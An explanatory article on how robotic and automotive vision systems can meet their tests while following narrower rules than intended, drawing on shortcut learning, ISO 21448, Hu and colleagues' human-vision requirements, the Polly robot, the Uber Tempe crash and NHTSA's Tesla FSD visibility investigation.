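# Gaps between specified and implemented capabilities in robotic vision systems

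## What a robot vision system is meant to do and what it may do instead

A robotic vision system is a machine that uses camera images to guide physical action. A robot arm uses them to reach for objects, a driving system to steer and brake, and an inspection line to pull faulty parts off a conveyor. People buy and build these systems to do specific tasks, such as fetching a mug, stopping for pedestrians, or rejecting cracked castings. The program follows a rule that turns pixels into movement, and that rule can produce the intended behavior in every trial but different behavior in other situations. For example, an arm that returns to the spot where the mug stood during training looks the same as an arm that finds mugs, until someone moves the mug.

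### From camera image to movement

A camera produces a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for brightness and colour. The older way to turn these numbers into movement is to use a series of separate programs. A detector labels an object in the image and marks its location, for instance by drawing a box around a mug. Another program estimates the object's distance, using a depth sensor or two views of the scene, and calculates its position relative to the robot's base. A planner computes a path that brings the gripper there without hitting the table, and a controller drives the motors along it. A general-purpose AI model can now do the detector's job. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, the model answers a request to locate an object with image coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, which a developer's code can pass on to the arm. With either kind of detector,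 an engineer can check the intermediate results and trace the fault to the detector if the box is around a bowl instead of the mug.

Much current research replaces the chain with a single learned policy. A policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and other inputs into robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

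Here Iₜ stands for the camera images at time t, ℓₜ for the written instruction, qₜ for the robot's joint and gripper positions, and Aₜ for a short sequence of future movements. Given the first three, the policy π assigns a probability to each possible sequence of movements. This scheme does not require the network to compute where the mug is. If it does, that computation is spread across millions or billions of weights.

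A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers take a network that has already learned to answer questions about pictures from web images and text, then train it further on robot data. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google model. Many systems now combine the two designs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans the steps of a task and a VLA that turns them into motor control. Such a system can therefore write a sensible plan but carry it out with a policy that follows a much cruder rule.

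These policies learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. Each recorded moment pairs what the cameras showed with what the person did next. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its output for each recorded image is close to the recorded movement. The amount of data varies widely. By Kadam and Parsa's account, the early policy RT-1 learned from about 130,000 recorded attempts and the VLA π₀ from about 10,000 hours, while several groups have taught a policy a new task with around 50 demonstrations. The recordings don't capture why the person made each movement, so a person who reaches left because the mug is there produces the same data as a person who always reaches left.

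### Four capabilities under one name

It helps to distinguish four kinds of capability that everyday speech treats as one. The intended capability is what people want the system to do, such as find and fetch any mug in a kitchen. The specified capability is what the written requirement, test or score defines in its place. The implemented capability is what the system's working rule does across all conditions, tested or not. The tested capability is the part of the implemented capability that people have observed in trials.

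*The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems*, written by the roboticist Cindy Grimm for the Brookings Institution, gives an example of how a robot's specified and implemented capabilities can differ. A buyer asks for a robot that can see apples and pick them up, and requires it to collect at least 80% of them without bruising. The developer builds a camera program that looks for red pixels in a rough circle. In use, the robot comes across a picture of a hot air balloon on somebody's shirt and tries to drive its gripper through the person to get it. The table below applies the example to every pair of levels. The bruising requirement, the red circle and the balloon are Grimm's, and the other details extend her example.

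| Levels | Where a gap can open | With the apple robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and specified | The requirement omits what its writer took for granted | To the buyer "don't bruise" implies "don't drop"; to the developer it does not |
| Specified and implemented | The working rule covers only part of what the words mean | "Apple" becomes "red pixels in a rough circle" |
| Specified and tested | The trials cover less than the requirement | The requirement covers all apples; the test tray holds red ones |
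| Implemented and tested | The rule will run in conditions that no trial included | No trial contains a red circle that is not an apple |
| Intended and tested | People read the score as a measure of the ability they wanted | A good result on the tray passes for "it can pick up apples" |
| Intended and implemented | Any of the gaps above can end here, where the harm occurs | The gripper heads for the balloon |

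Grimm points out that the balloon accident would baffle someone who knows only that the robot "sees apples", but wouldn't surprise anyone who knows about the red circle. She recommends pedantic, mechanical wording, such as saying that the robot "detects an object that has the appearance of an apple". This works well for a chain of separate programs, because somebody wrote or at least chose each part. It works less well for a policy trained to turn images directly into movements, because no engineer chose the rule and so none can simply put it in the data sheet.

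The red circle is a proxy, a narrower rule or measure that matches the intended capability under some conditions but not others. A proxy is usually called a shortcut when the system learns it from data because an irrelevant feature happened to predict the right answer in training.

### Why different rules can earn the same score

Let T be the set of n situations in a test, and let f be a rule that produces an action f(x) in each situation x. Write s(x, f(x)) = 1 if that action counts as a success and 0 if it does not. The score is then

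score(f) = (1/n) Σ s(x, f(x)), summed over every x in T

The formula uses f only at the situations in T, so two rules f and g that agree on all of T get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. Two rules that move the arm quite differently in those situations also tie if both end with the mug in the gripper, because s records only success or failure.

More trials under the same conditions do not show whether a system has the specified capability or a different one that produces the same results. For example, 300 successes in 300 independent trials show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate under the test conditions is below about 1%, but the failure rate under other conditions could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

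Suppose a red mug is on the left of the table in every demonstration and every test, and nothing else in view is red. The rules "go left", "go to the red thing" and "find the mug" would each score 100%, but they can send the robot to different places once the scene changes.

| Scene | "Go left" | "Go to the red thing" | "Find the mug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug on the left, as in training | Takes the mug | Takes the mug | Takes the mug |
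| Red mug moved to the right | Closes on empty table | Takes the mug | Takes the mug |
| Mug recoloured blue, still on the left | Takes the mug | Has no target | Takes the mug |
| Red mug on the left, red bowl added on the right | Takes the mug | May take either | Takes the mug |

If the mug is moved, a robot following the rule "go left" fails, but one following "go to the red thing" still succeeds. Recolouring the mug does the reverse. An evaluator who makes only one of these changes could therefore certify a robot that cannot recognise mugs. Even success in every scene in the table does not show that a robot can recognise them. Consider a rule that goes to whatever is red, prefers the left-hand object if two are red, and goes left if nothing is. It succeeds in every scene in the table but fails when a blue mug stands on the right. A trained network could plausibly learn such a mixture,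 because it can respond to position and colour at once. Each new kind of test eliminates some candidate rules, but no finite set of tests eliminates all but one, so it is important to choose tests that target the proxies people have most reason to suspect.

### Performance and competence

Observers tend to skip this reasoning. They see a robot do one thing and assume it has the abilities that usually come with that thing in a person. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, describes the error as confusing performance on a specific task with the kind of general competence a human has.

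*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) describes a network that labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also point to the baby and work out where to hold a bottle, but the networks of the day could not. The example is now dated, since current models routinely return points and boxes for the objects they name. The distinction between performance and competence has held up better because it concerns what an observer infers from performance. Labelling a baby and locating it go together in people, so one is good evidence of the other, but they go together in a machine only if its design or training has joined them.

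Only testing can show how narrow a given system is, though Brooks tends to assume the worst. Inferring general ability from a few successful tasks is misleading with recent robots too. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a video of robots putting a tape into a boombox, screwing in a light bulb and tying up a rubbish bag. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reported that the company had trained the model specifically for every task in the video, so the video is weak evidence that the robots were generally handy. An excellent result on one task may even suggest that a robot can do fewer others. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, stressed in November 2026 that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and a wide range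 of tasks.

### Unreliable robots and hidden operators

A robot can fail even when it follows a suitable rule rather than a proxy, because the gripper slips or the depth estimate is a centimetre off. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reported that, in a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays with 96% success. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone what kind of failure made up the other 4%.

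The pattern of failures can indicate whether a robot is generally unreliable or depends on a proxy. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 trials, with ten trials in each of ten layouts. If it succeeds about nine times in every layout, it is unreliable. If it succeeds every time in nine layouts and never in the tenth, a proxy is the better explanation, and a better gripper will not help. Real results are seldom this clear. Kadam and Parsa cite tests in which two VLAs that scored above 90% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, fell to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions. This looks far more like a conditional failure than general unreliability, but it does not identify the rule the models were following. Identifying that rule requires looking at where the arm went.

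A hidden operator is a different problem from a proxy. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* describes companies that hide their reliance on people, including a large retailer whose checkout-free shops depended on remote workers reviewing video of the customers. Remote help is deceptive only when the company conceals it, because the audience is then wrong about who or what produced the behaviour. With a proxy, the robot really did act alone, and everyone involved may be honest, including developers who were misled by the same scores as their customers. Rearranging the scene is a good way to expose a proxy, but it is nearly useless for finding an operator, because a person can find a blue mug on the right and would pass every row of the mug table. Finding an operator takes evidence about who sent the commands.

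### The network that learned the weather

Teachers of machine learning have long illustrated proxies with a story about tanks. In one common version, the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it correctly classifies all 100 photographs they had held back. But it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The story's logic is sound, because the held-back photographs shared the weather of the training photographs, so a network that detected clouds would score as well on them as one that detected tanks.

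The incident in the neural net tank story probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected tellings going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the country, whether the tanks were real or plywood, which set of pictures was sunny, and whether the telltale feature was cloud, shadow or how the film was developed. In the earliest printed version, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart call the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year without calling it a legend.

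Branwen traces the tank story's likely origin to a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in about the early 1960s on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone ever confirmed his suggestion. Branwen thinks, but cannot prove, that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who were trying to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. Their image processing also appears to have removed overall brightness, the cue Fredkin had asked about. The AI Incident Database nonetheless lists the story as Incident 29, with Branwen's article attached, so the listing is not evidence that the incident happened.

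Branwen concludes more broadly that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers of image classifiers now standardise brightness and train on shifted, cropped and recoloured copies of each picture, which makes a cue like the weather harder to exploit. This is a fair point about classifiers, but it applies poorly to the arm and the mug. A robot needs position to reach for anything, so its developers cannot train it to ignore position the way they train a classifier to ignore brightness.

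The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes, describes a real case. His group was building a classifier for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a network's output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advised always randomising the order of the work, even without knowing what problem this prevents.

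## Written requirements for machine vision and the conditions they leave out

Dietterich's insect classifier used bubbles to identify specimens. A biologist would never use them, so the requirement "Identify the class of each specimen" would seem complete without mentioning them. Requirements for robots and cars also name what the machine should see but leave out most of the conditions in which it has to see it. Engineers have several ways of filling in those conditions, but all of them leave gaps.

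### Why "detect pedestrians" is harder to specify than "stop within 20 metres"

"Stop within 20 metres" is incomplete too, but an engineer can work out what is missing. Ignoring the moment before the brakes act, a car travelling at speed v on a level road stops in a distance of about

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is 9.8 m/s². At 50 km/h, a car stops in about 14 metres on dry asphalt with a μ of 0.7, but needs about 25 metres on a wet road with a μ of 0.4. The same car therefore passes or fails depending on the weather. The formula also shows how to repair the requirement, which is to add the speed and the road surface. After that, anyone with a tape measure can check it.

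No formula defines which pixels in a camera image show a pedestrian. The word "pedestrian" covers a child half hidden by a parked car and a person in a wheelchair, but not a mannequin in a shop window. People may disagree about a cyclist who has got off to push. Even after defining the word, the writer of a requirement has to choose a distance, a minimum visible part of the body, a range of lighting and an acceptable number of misses. These variables affect one another, and nobody has a complete list of them.

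Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that developers use machine learning for vision because it is hard to write down rules for recognizing things such as pedestrians. A developer who had such a rule could program it and test against it. Without one, the developer trains a network on examples and has no rule to check the network against.

In practice, developers specify much of what a vision system should do through labelled examples. Each example gives the right answer for one image, and the developer hopes that the network will treat other images as a person would. If labellers skip people who are more than half hidden, those people count as background in the dataset, whatever the written requirement was.

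A test protocol replaces an open-ended requirement such as "detect pedestrians" with a procedure. A tester might move one particular dummy across the track at walking pace, drive the car towards it at 40 km/h in daylight, and repeat the run five times. This procedure is as precise as a stopping distance, and different laboratories can compare their results. However, it covers far fewer conditions than the original requirement, and manufacturers usually know the procedure in advance.

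An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, light and speed, in which a manufacturer declares a system fit to work. The term comes from driving, but the idea applies to any vision system. An inspection camera's domain might be one model of casting, under one lamp, at one conveyor speed, and a factory can enforce that domain by building a box around the camera. A road can't be enclosed this way, so a person or some part of the system has to notice when the car leaves its domain. If the software does this, it has to recognise conditions such as fog, which is another vision task that is hard to specify.

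The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) faced this problem when it had to define reduced visibility for an investigation of Tesla. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) applies the term to circumstances, such as airborne particles or light sources, that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep its system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. This definition works for crashes that have already happened, but it identifies the condition by its effect on the system, so nobody could use it to decide beforehand whether this morning's haze is within the domain. That would require measurable limits, which NHTSA also requests from Tesla, giving visibility range and fog density as examples.

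### Missing requirements and limited machines

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when no part has broken. It distinguishes two causes. An insufficient specification omits a situation, so a system can meet the specification and still be dangerous. A performance limitation means that the sensor or software cannot handle a situation the specification covers. Both can stay hidden for years until what the standard calls a triggering condition, such as a low sun, exposes them.

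If the requirement for a camera that rejects faulty castings lists cracks but omits pores, the camera will pass porous castings however sharp its lens is. The remedy is to rewrite the requirement and retrain the software. If the requirement lists cracks down to a tenth of a millimetre and the camera cannot resolve anything that small, the factory instead needs a better camera or has to stop using this one for fine cracks.

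The distinction is harder to draw for a trained network. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in fog and its training images contain no fog. One engineer could call this a performance limitation, because the requirement said "pedestrians" and the network missed some. Another could reply that the training images were the real specification and that they left out fog. Both descriptions are fair. The standard is still useful here because it leads people to check the wording and the data as well as the sensor.

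ISO 21448 also sorts driving situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can fix or exclude the hazardous situations they know about. They can only search for the unknown ones, by driving, simulating and studying crashes, until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They can't show that no unknown hazards remain, for the same reason that no finite set of tests singles out the rule "find the mug".

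### Using human vision as the reference

Hu and colleagues propose a way to write part of a vision requirement without defining the object. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. For example, people can recognise a car through a fair amount of frost on the lens, so a vision program should too. An experiment can measure how much frost there can be before people fail to recognise the car.

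This needs a measure of how much an image has changed. The settings of an image editor will not do, because brightening a dark photograph helps the viewer while brightening a pale one hides things. Hu and colleagues use a measure of perceived quality instead, called visual information fidelity (VIF). It gives 1 for an image as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the image gets worse. For an original image x and an altered version x′, they define the visual change as

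Δ(x, x′) = 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

They then state two requirements. The first is correctness-preservation:

m(f, altered images with Δ ≤ t) ≥ m(f, original images)

Here f is the vision program, m is its accuracy, and t is the largest change that leaves human accuracy intact. The program must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. The other requirement, prediction-preservation, concerns consistency:

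s(f, altered images with Δ ≤ t′) ≥ s(f, altered images with Δ ≤ ε)

In this formula, s is the share of altered images that get the same label as their originals, t′ is the largest change that leaves human consistency intact, and ε is a very small change. This check doesn't require labeled test images because it compares the program's answers with one another.

To find t and t′, Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 people online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers kept the exposure short to make the comparison with a machine fair. They used eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur, noise and changes of contrast, picked with a checklist of hazards for computer vision. For each kind they prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. They sorted the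 pairs by Δ and looked for the point where the drop in human performance became statistically significant. For frost, accuracy held until a Δ of 0.84 and consistency until 0.91. A computer can check the resulting requirement that accuracy at recognising cars must not fall when frost alters an image by a Δ of up to 0.84.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were often tiny. ResNet50, a widely used network, labelled 99.57% of the original images correctly and 99.07% of the frosted ones. The pass mark was also very hard to reach. For images with added noise, the estimated drop in ResNet50's accuracy was 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, a program needs

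0 ≥ drop + 1.645 × standard deviation

and here the right-hand side comes to about 0.0145. With that much uncertainty, a program would have to do a full percentage point better on noisy images than on clean ones, and a program that already gets 99.5% of the clean ones right has no room to. The failure of all 13 is therefore weaker evidence against them than it sounds.

One network ranked second of seven for accuracy on JPEG-compressed images, both on an existing benchmark and on Hu and colleagues' own accuracy requirement, but it ranked last for consistency because many of its individual answers changed even though its overall accuracy held up. Hu and colleagues also found that the existing benchmarks favoured some strengths of alteration, often the mild ones, over others, so a network could score well and still do poorly on images with heavier frost that people can see through.

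Hu and colleagues tested the method on only one task and eight alterations, and the thresholds do not carry over to other images. With a second set of much blurrier photographs, the frost threshold for accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.61. They also weighted every strength of alteration equally, although they note that heavy snow matters less to a car in the tropics. Because the accuracy requirement applies to an average over the whole permitted range, a program could do badly on the heaviest frost and still meet the requirement by doing well on the rest of the range.

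A more basic limit is that the requirement compares a program's accuracy on altered images only with its own accuracy on the originals. Hu and colleagues illustrate the accuracy formula with a classifier that gets one image in three right both before and after a change in brightness, and this classifier passes. A program that recognises cars by the road beneath them would also pass, as long as the road stays visible through the frost. The method tests only whether a program can cope with a worse image of the same scene, so it cannot show whether the program is using the car itself, or whether it would recognise a mug in a new place or a pedestrian where nobody expected one. It also does not cover conditions in which people cannot see well enough either, such as thick fog, where a careful driver slows down or stops.

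### Polly, a robot with its conditions written down

A narrow visual rule can be good engineering if its designer knows what it depends on. *Polly* (Ian Horswill, 1993) describes a robot that gave tours of the seventh floor of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It roamed the corridors, and when somebody approached, it offered a tour and asked the visitor to accept by waving a foot, because its camera pointed at the floor. The robot processed 15 images a second, each 64 by 48 pixels, with less than a thousand lines of code apart from device drivers and data structures. Its basic movement system ran for hundreds of hours.

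Horswill made this possible by listing features of the building and working out which calculation each of them made unnecessary. The laboratory's carpet had no pattern, so any visible edge on the floor was probably an obstacle. The floor was flat and obstacles stood on it, so an obstacle that appeared higher in the image was farther away. Together these give a very short rule for measuring distance:

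distance in direction x ≈ the smallest height y at which the point (x, y) is not floor

For each column of the image, the program finds the lowest pixel that is not plain carpet. It treats an edge as a sign of an obstacle and the pixel's height in the image as a proxy for distance. The table shows what each rule assumed and what happened when the building did not meet that assumption.

| Condition | Rule it permits | What happened where the condition failed |
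|---|---|---|
| The carpet has no pattern | Treat anything with edges as an obstacle | Polly braked for reflections on a shiny floor and for strong shadows, and could mistake the line between two carpets for an obstacle |
| Obstacles stand on a flat floor | Judge distance by height in the image | Horswill reports no failure |
| Corridors allow only a few viewpoints | Recognise a place from a stored view or a few features | Polly missed landmarks in wide, cluttered corridors and while straightening up after an obstacle |
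| Objects in a stored view stay where they are | Match the camera image to the stored one | Polly could not recognise the kitchen from one direction after someone moved the water bottles in its doorway |

In ten trials, the robot Polly recognised the kitchen eight times when heading west and ten times when heading east. The westward score depended on the water bottles. Horswill knew this because he had chosen the matching method, and he called place recognition the weakest part of the system. He used stored images only for the kitchen and relied elsewhere on corridor junctions, which, unlike the bottles, do not move.

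Most of the obstacle errors in Horswill's account were also on the safe side, since a robot that brakes for a shadow loses only time. This was partly luck, because the robot could also drive into a wall it failed to see, and during a visit to Brown University the boundary between floor and wall was sometimes too faint for Polly's edge detector. Horswill also gave Polly overlapping methods. If its estimate of the corridor's direction was wrong, a separate routine that kept the distances to left and right equal would compensate, and another would stop the robot before a collision.

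The written conditions are most useful when someone wants to move the robot. An engineer taking Polly to a new building can check the carpet before switching the robot on. If the carpet is patterned, the engineer knows that the edge detector must be replaced, but that the distance rule still works if another method separates floor from obstacles. Developers of learned policies rarely have a list of such conditions.

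### Driving cases

Roads are much less orderly than a laboratory corridor, and people drive in all kinds of places. In each case below, the requirement sounded sensible, but its implementation encountered a condition it did not handle.

| Case | Requirement | Implementation | Missed condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | Avoid people on the road | Predict where an object will go from its class and its recent track | A woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing | The car killed her |
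| Automatic emergency braking, tests of 2025 | Brake for pedestrians | Each manufacturer's own sensors and software | Reflective clothing at night | Two of three cars hit the dummy in most runs |
| Tesla's camera warning | Tell the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough | Software that Tesla introduced when it gave up radar | Glare, fog and airborne dust | NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal |

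The Tempe crash is mostly a case of insufficient specification. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at about 70 km/h and was more than 100 metres away. By the stopping formula, it needed less than 30 metres to brake on dry asphalt. But Uber's developers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched back and forth between these classes. Each time it changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road.

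The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The software used "pedestrians cross at crossings" as a proxy, and a better sensor would not have helped.

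The failures in the reflective-clothing tests look more like a performance limitation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, drove three 2023 models towards an adult dummy at about 40 km/h in the dark. The researchers varied the street lighting and the dummy's outfit, which ranged from plain dark clothes to clothes with reflective material. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. These percentages combine all the outfits, so they do not show how much of the difference came from the reflective material. The Subaru's result shows that a car on sale at the time could avoid the dummy in these conditions.

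Reflective strips help human drivers see a pedestrian at night, so it is especially bad for a braking system to miss a pedestrian wearing them. Hu and colleagues' principle covers this failure, because a change that makes a person easier for humans to see should not make that person harder for a machine to detect. Their procedure would not have found the failure, because it alters the whole image with frost or blur and never changes a person's clothing. A test protocol that always uses the same dummy in the same clothes would not have found it either.

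### Tesla's warning about its own cameras

The Tesla case concerns a system's ability to recognise the limits of the conditions it can operate in. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" as part of that change. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* reports that Tesla has described the requirement to the agency as detecting when the cameras have trouble seeing and alerting the driver.

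NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. In the most serious, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, which now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which caused the pedestrian's death and one injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency also found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

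The alleged defect is that the system warns drivers late or not at all when its cameras can't see well. Any camera can lose sight of the road in low sun, and a driver who knows this has happened can take over, but NHTSA is concerned that drivers may not have known. NHTSA's own standard is also imprecise. The agency asks whether the system warns "appropriately" and leaves the driver "sufficient time to respond", but doesn't specify a number of seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres each second, so what the software has to detect depends heavily on whether "sufficient" means two seconds or eight.

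Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls this a failing grade. But the older version had failed in all nine cases, so the figure does not measure how often the update works in fog or glare. Tesla also did not say the update would have prevented those three crashes, only that it might have affected them. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

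The total of nine is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents. It has asked Tesla for the monthly distance driven with FSD engaged and for the number of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, so that it can calculate rates.

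In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA in effect asks Tesla to write down the missing specification. It asks which conditions weaken the system, which the system recognises while continuing to drive, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. It also asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training, validation and test data contained. Horswill could have answered similar questions about Polly from his list of conditions. If there were few fog examples, that would support the view that the gap began in the data, but would not prove it.

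The same letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. For each one, NHTSA asks whether it matches the system's intended capabilities, whether it matches those shown in testing or use, and whether it implies more than the system can do. In one statement, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes either statement has no reason to expect limits on the system's operational design domain. NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

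Part of the dispute is about radar, which fog and dust affect much less than they affect cameras. Musk, quoted by Jalopnik, argued publicly that vision had become so good that radar only added noise, and that because people drive with eyes and a brain, cars should be able to drive with cameras and a neural network. Like Hu and colleagues, he uses human vision as a reference, but his argument only gives a reason to think cameras can be enough where human eyes are enough. When the sun blinds people, they squint, lower the visor and slow down, and the investigation is about whether the car recognises when it is blinded.

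NHTSA has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. This is a guess based on the document's title, because its contents are not public. Private messages from Musk to Electrek's editor are firmer evidence. In them, Musk agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone but said that no such radar existed at the time, and the editor replied that it did.

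Outsiders can check little of this. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of the company's first response from the public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the agency's page for the case, nearly all of them either fully redacted or requests for redaction. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. An Engineering Analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall, so the agency has not yet found a defect, though the crashes are evidence of a possible one.

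In July 2026, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into false braking without a recall after complaints fell. A fall in complaints is reasonable evidence about braking, because drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason and some of them report it. It would be much weaker evidence about a visibility warning, because a driver who gets no warning in fog and doesn't hit anything has nothing to report. A developer who makes a system less sensitive to stop false alarms may also cause it to miss real hazards. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether its efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility had that effect.

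## How training data teaches a robot the wrong rule

NHTSA asked Tesla how many images of fog its training data contained, since a network trained on very few may handle fog badly. But even with plenty of images, a network can learn the wrong rule if something irrelevant appears in them whenever a particular action is right.

### How a shortcut forms

*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by demonstration, gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to make coffee and always puts the cup next to a bowl. The person ignores the bowl, but in the recordings its position predicts where the person reaches as well as the cup's does. A network can therefore match the recorded movements just as closely by finding the bowl and reaching beside it. The resulting policy picks up the cup in every training scene but fails once somebody moves the bowl.

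Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, turn this into a definition. They treat everything the policy receives, x, as the product of separate factors. Some factors, u, should determine the action, such as the object's position and the instruction. The others, v, should not, such as the camera's viewpoint and the background. If y is the correct action, then

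p(y | x) = p(y | u)

A policy π has learned a shortcut if its output also depends on v:

π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u)

This can happen when the two kinds of factors are not independent in the training data:

p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v)

The last inequality only makes a shortcut possible. Whether the network learns it depends largely on which factor is easier to learn from. Xing and colleagues use a very simple model to show why a network can come to rely on one factor more than the other. The policy's output is ω₁u + ω₂v, both weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its factor and the action, so the weight on a factor with five times the spread changes five times as much.

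A numerical example shows how much more a robot can learn to rely on viewpoint than on the task. Let u be 1 for one task and −1 for the other, let v be 5 and −5 for their respective viewpoints, and let the correct actions be 1 and −1. Either factor alone predicts the action perfectly. Training in small steps ends at ω₁ = 1/26 and ω₂ = 5/26. If the robot then gets the task u = 1 from the other viewpoint, v = −5, its output ω₁u + ω₂v is 1/26 − 25/26, or about −0.92. This is close to −1, the correct action for the other task. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also tend to learn simple, prominent patterns first.

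Large robot datasets contain many such patterns. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) combines more than a million recorded attempts from many separate collections, most of which contain fewer than ten tasks. Xing and colleagues found that only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one collection. By their measure, images also differed more between collections than instructions did, so the simple model suggests that a network would rely on the images. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different collection. In this error, called a scene shortcut, a policy does the task that went with the scene in training, whatever the instruction says.

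### Measuring the link between viewpoint and position

Xing and colleagues measure how closely u and v go together with normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a factor, measured in bits. A factor with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n, so four equally likely positions give 2 bits and a single fixed position gives 0. I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. The normalised value is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

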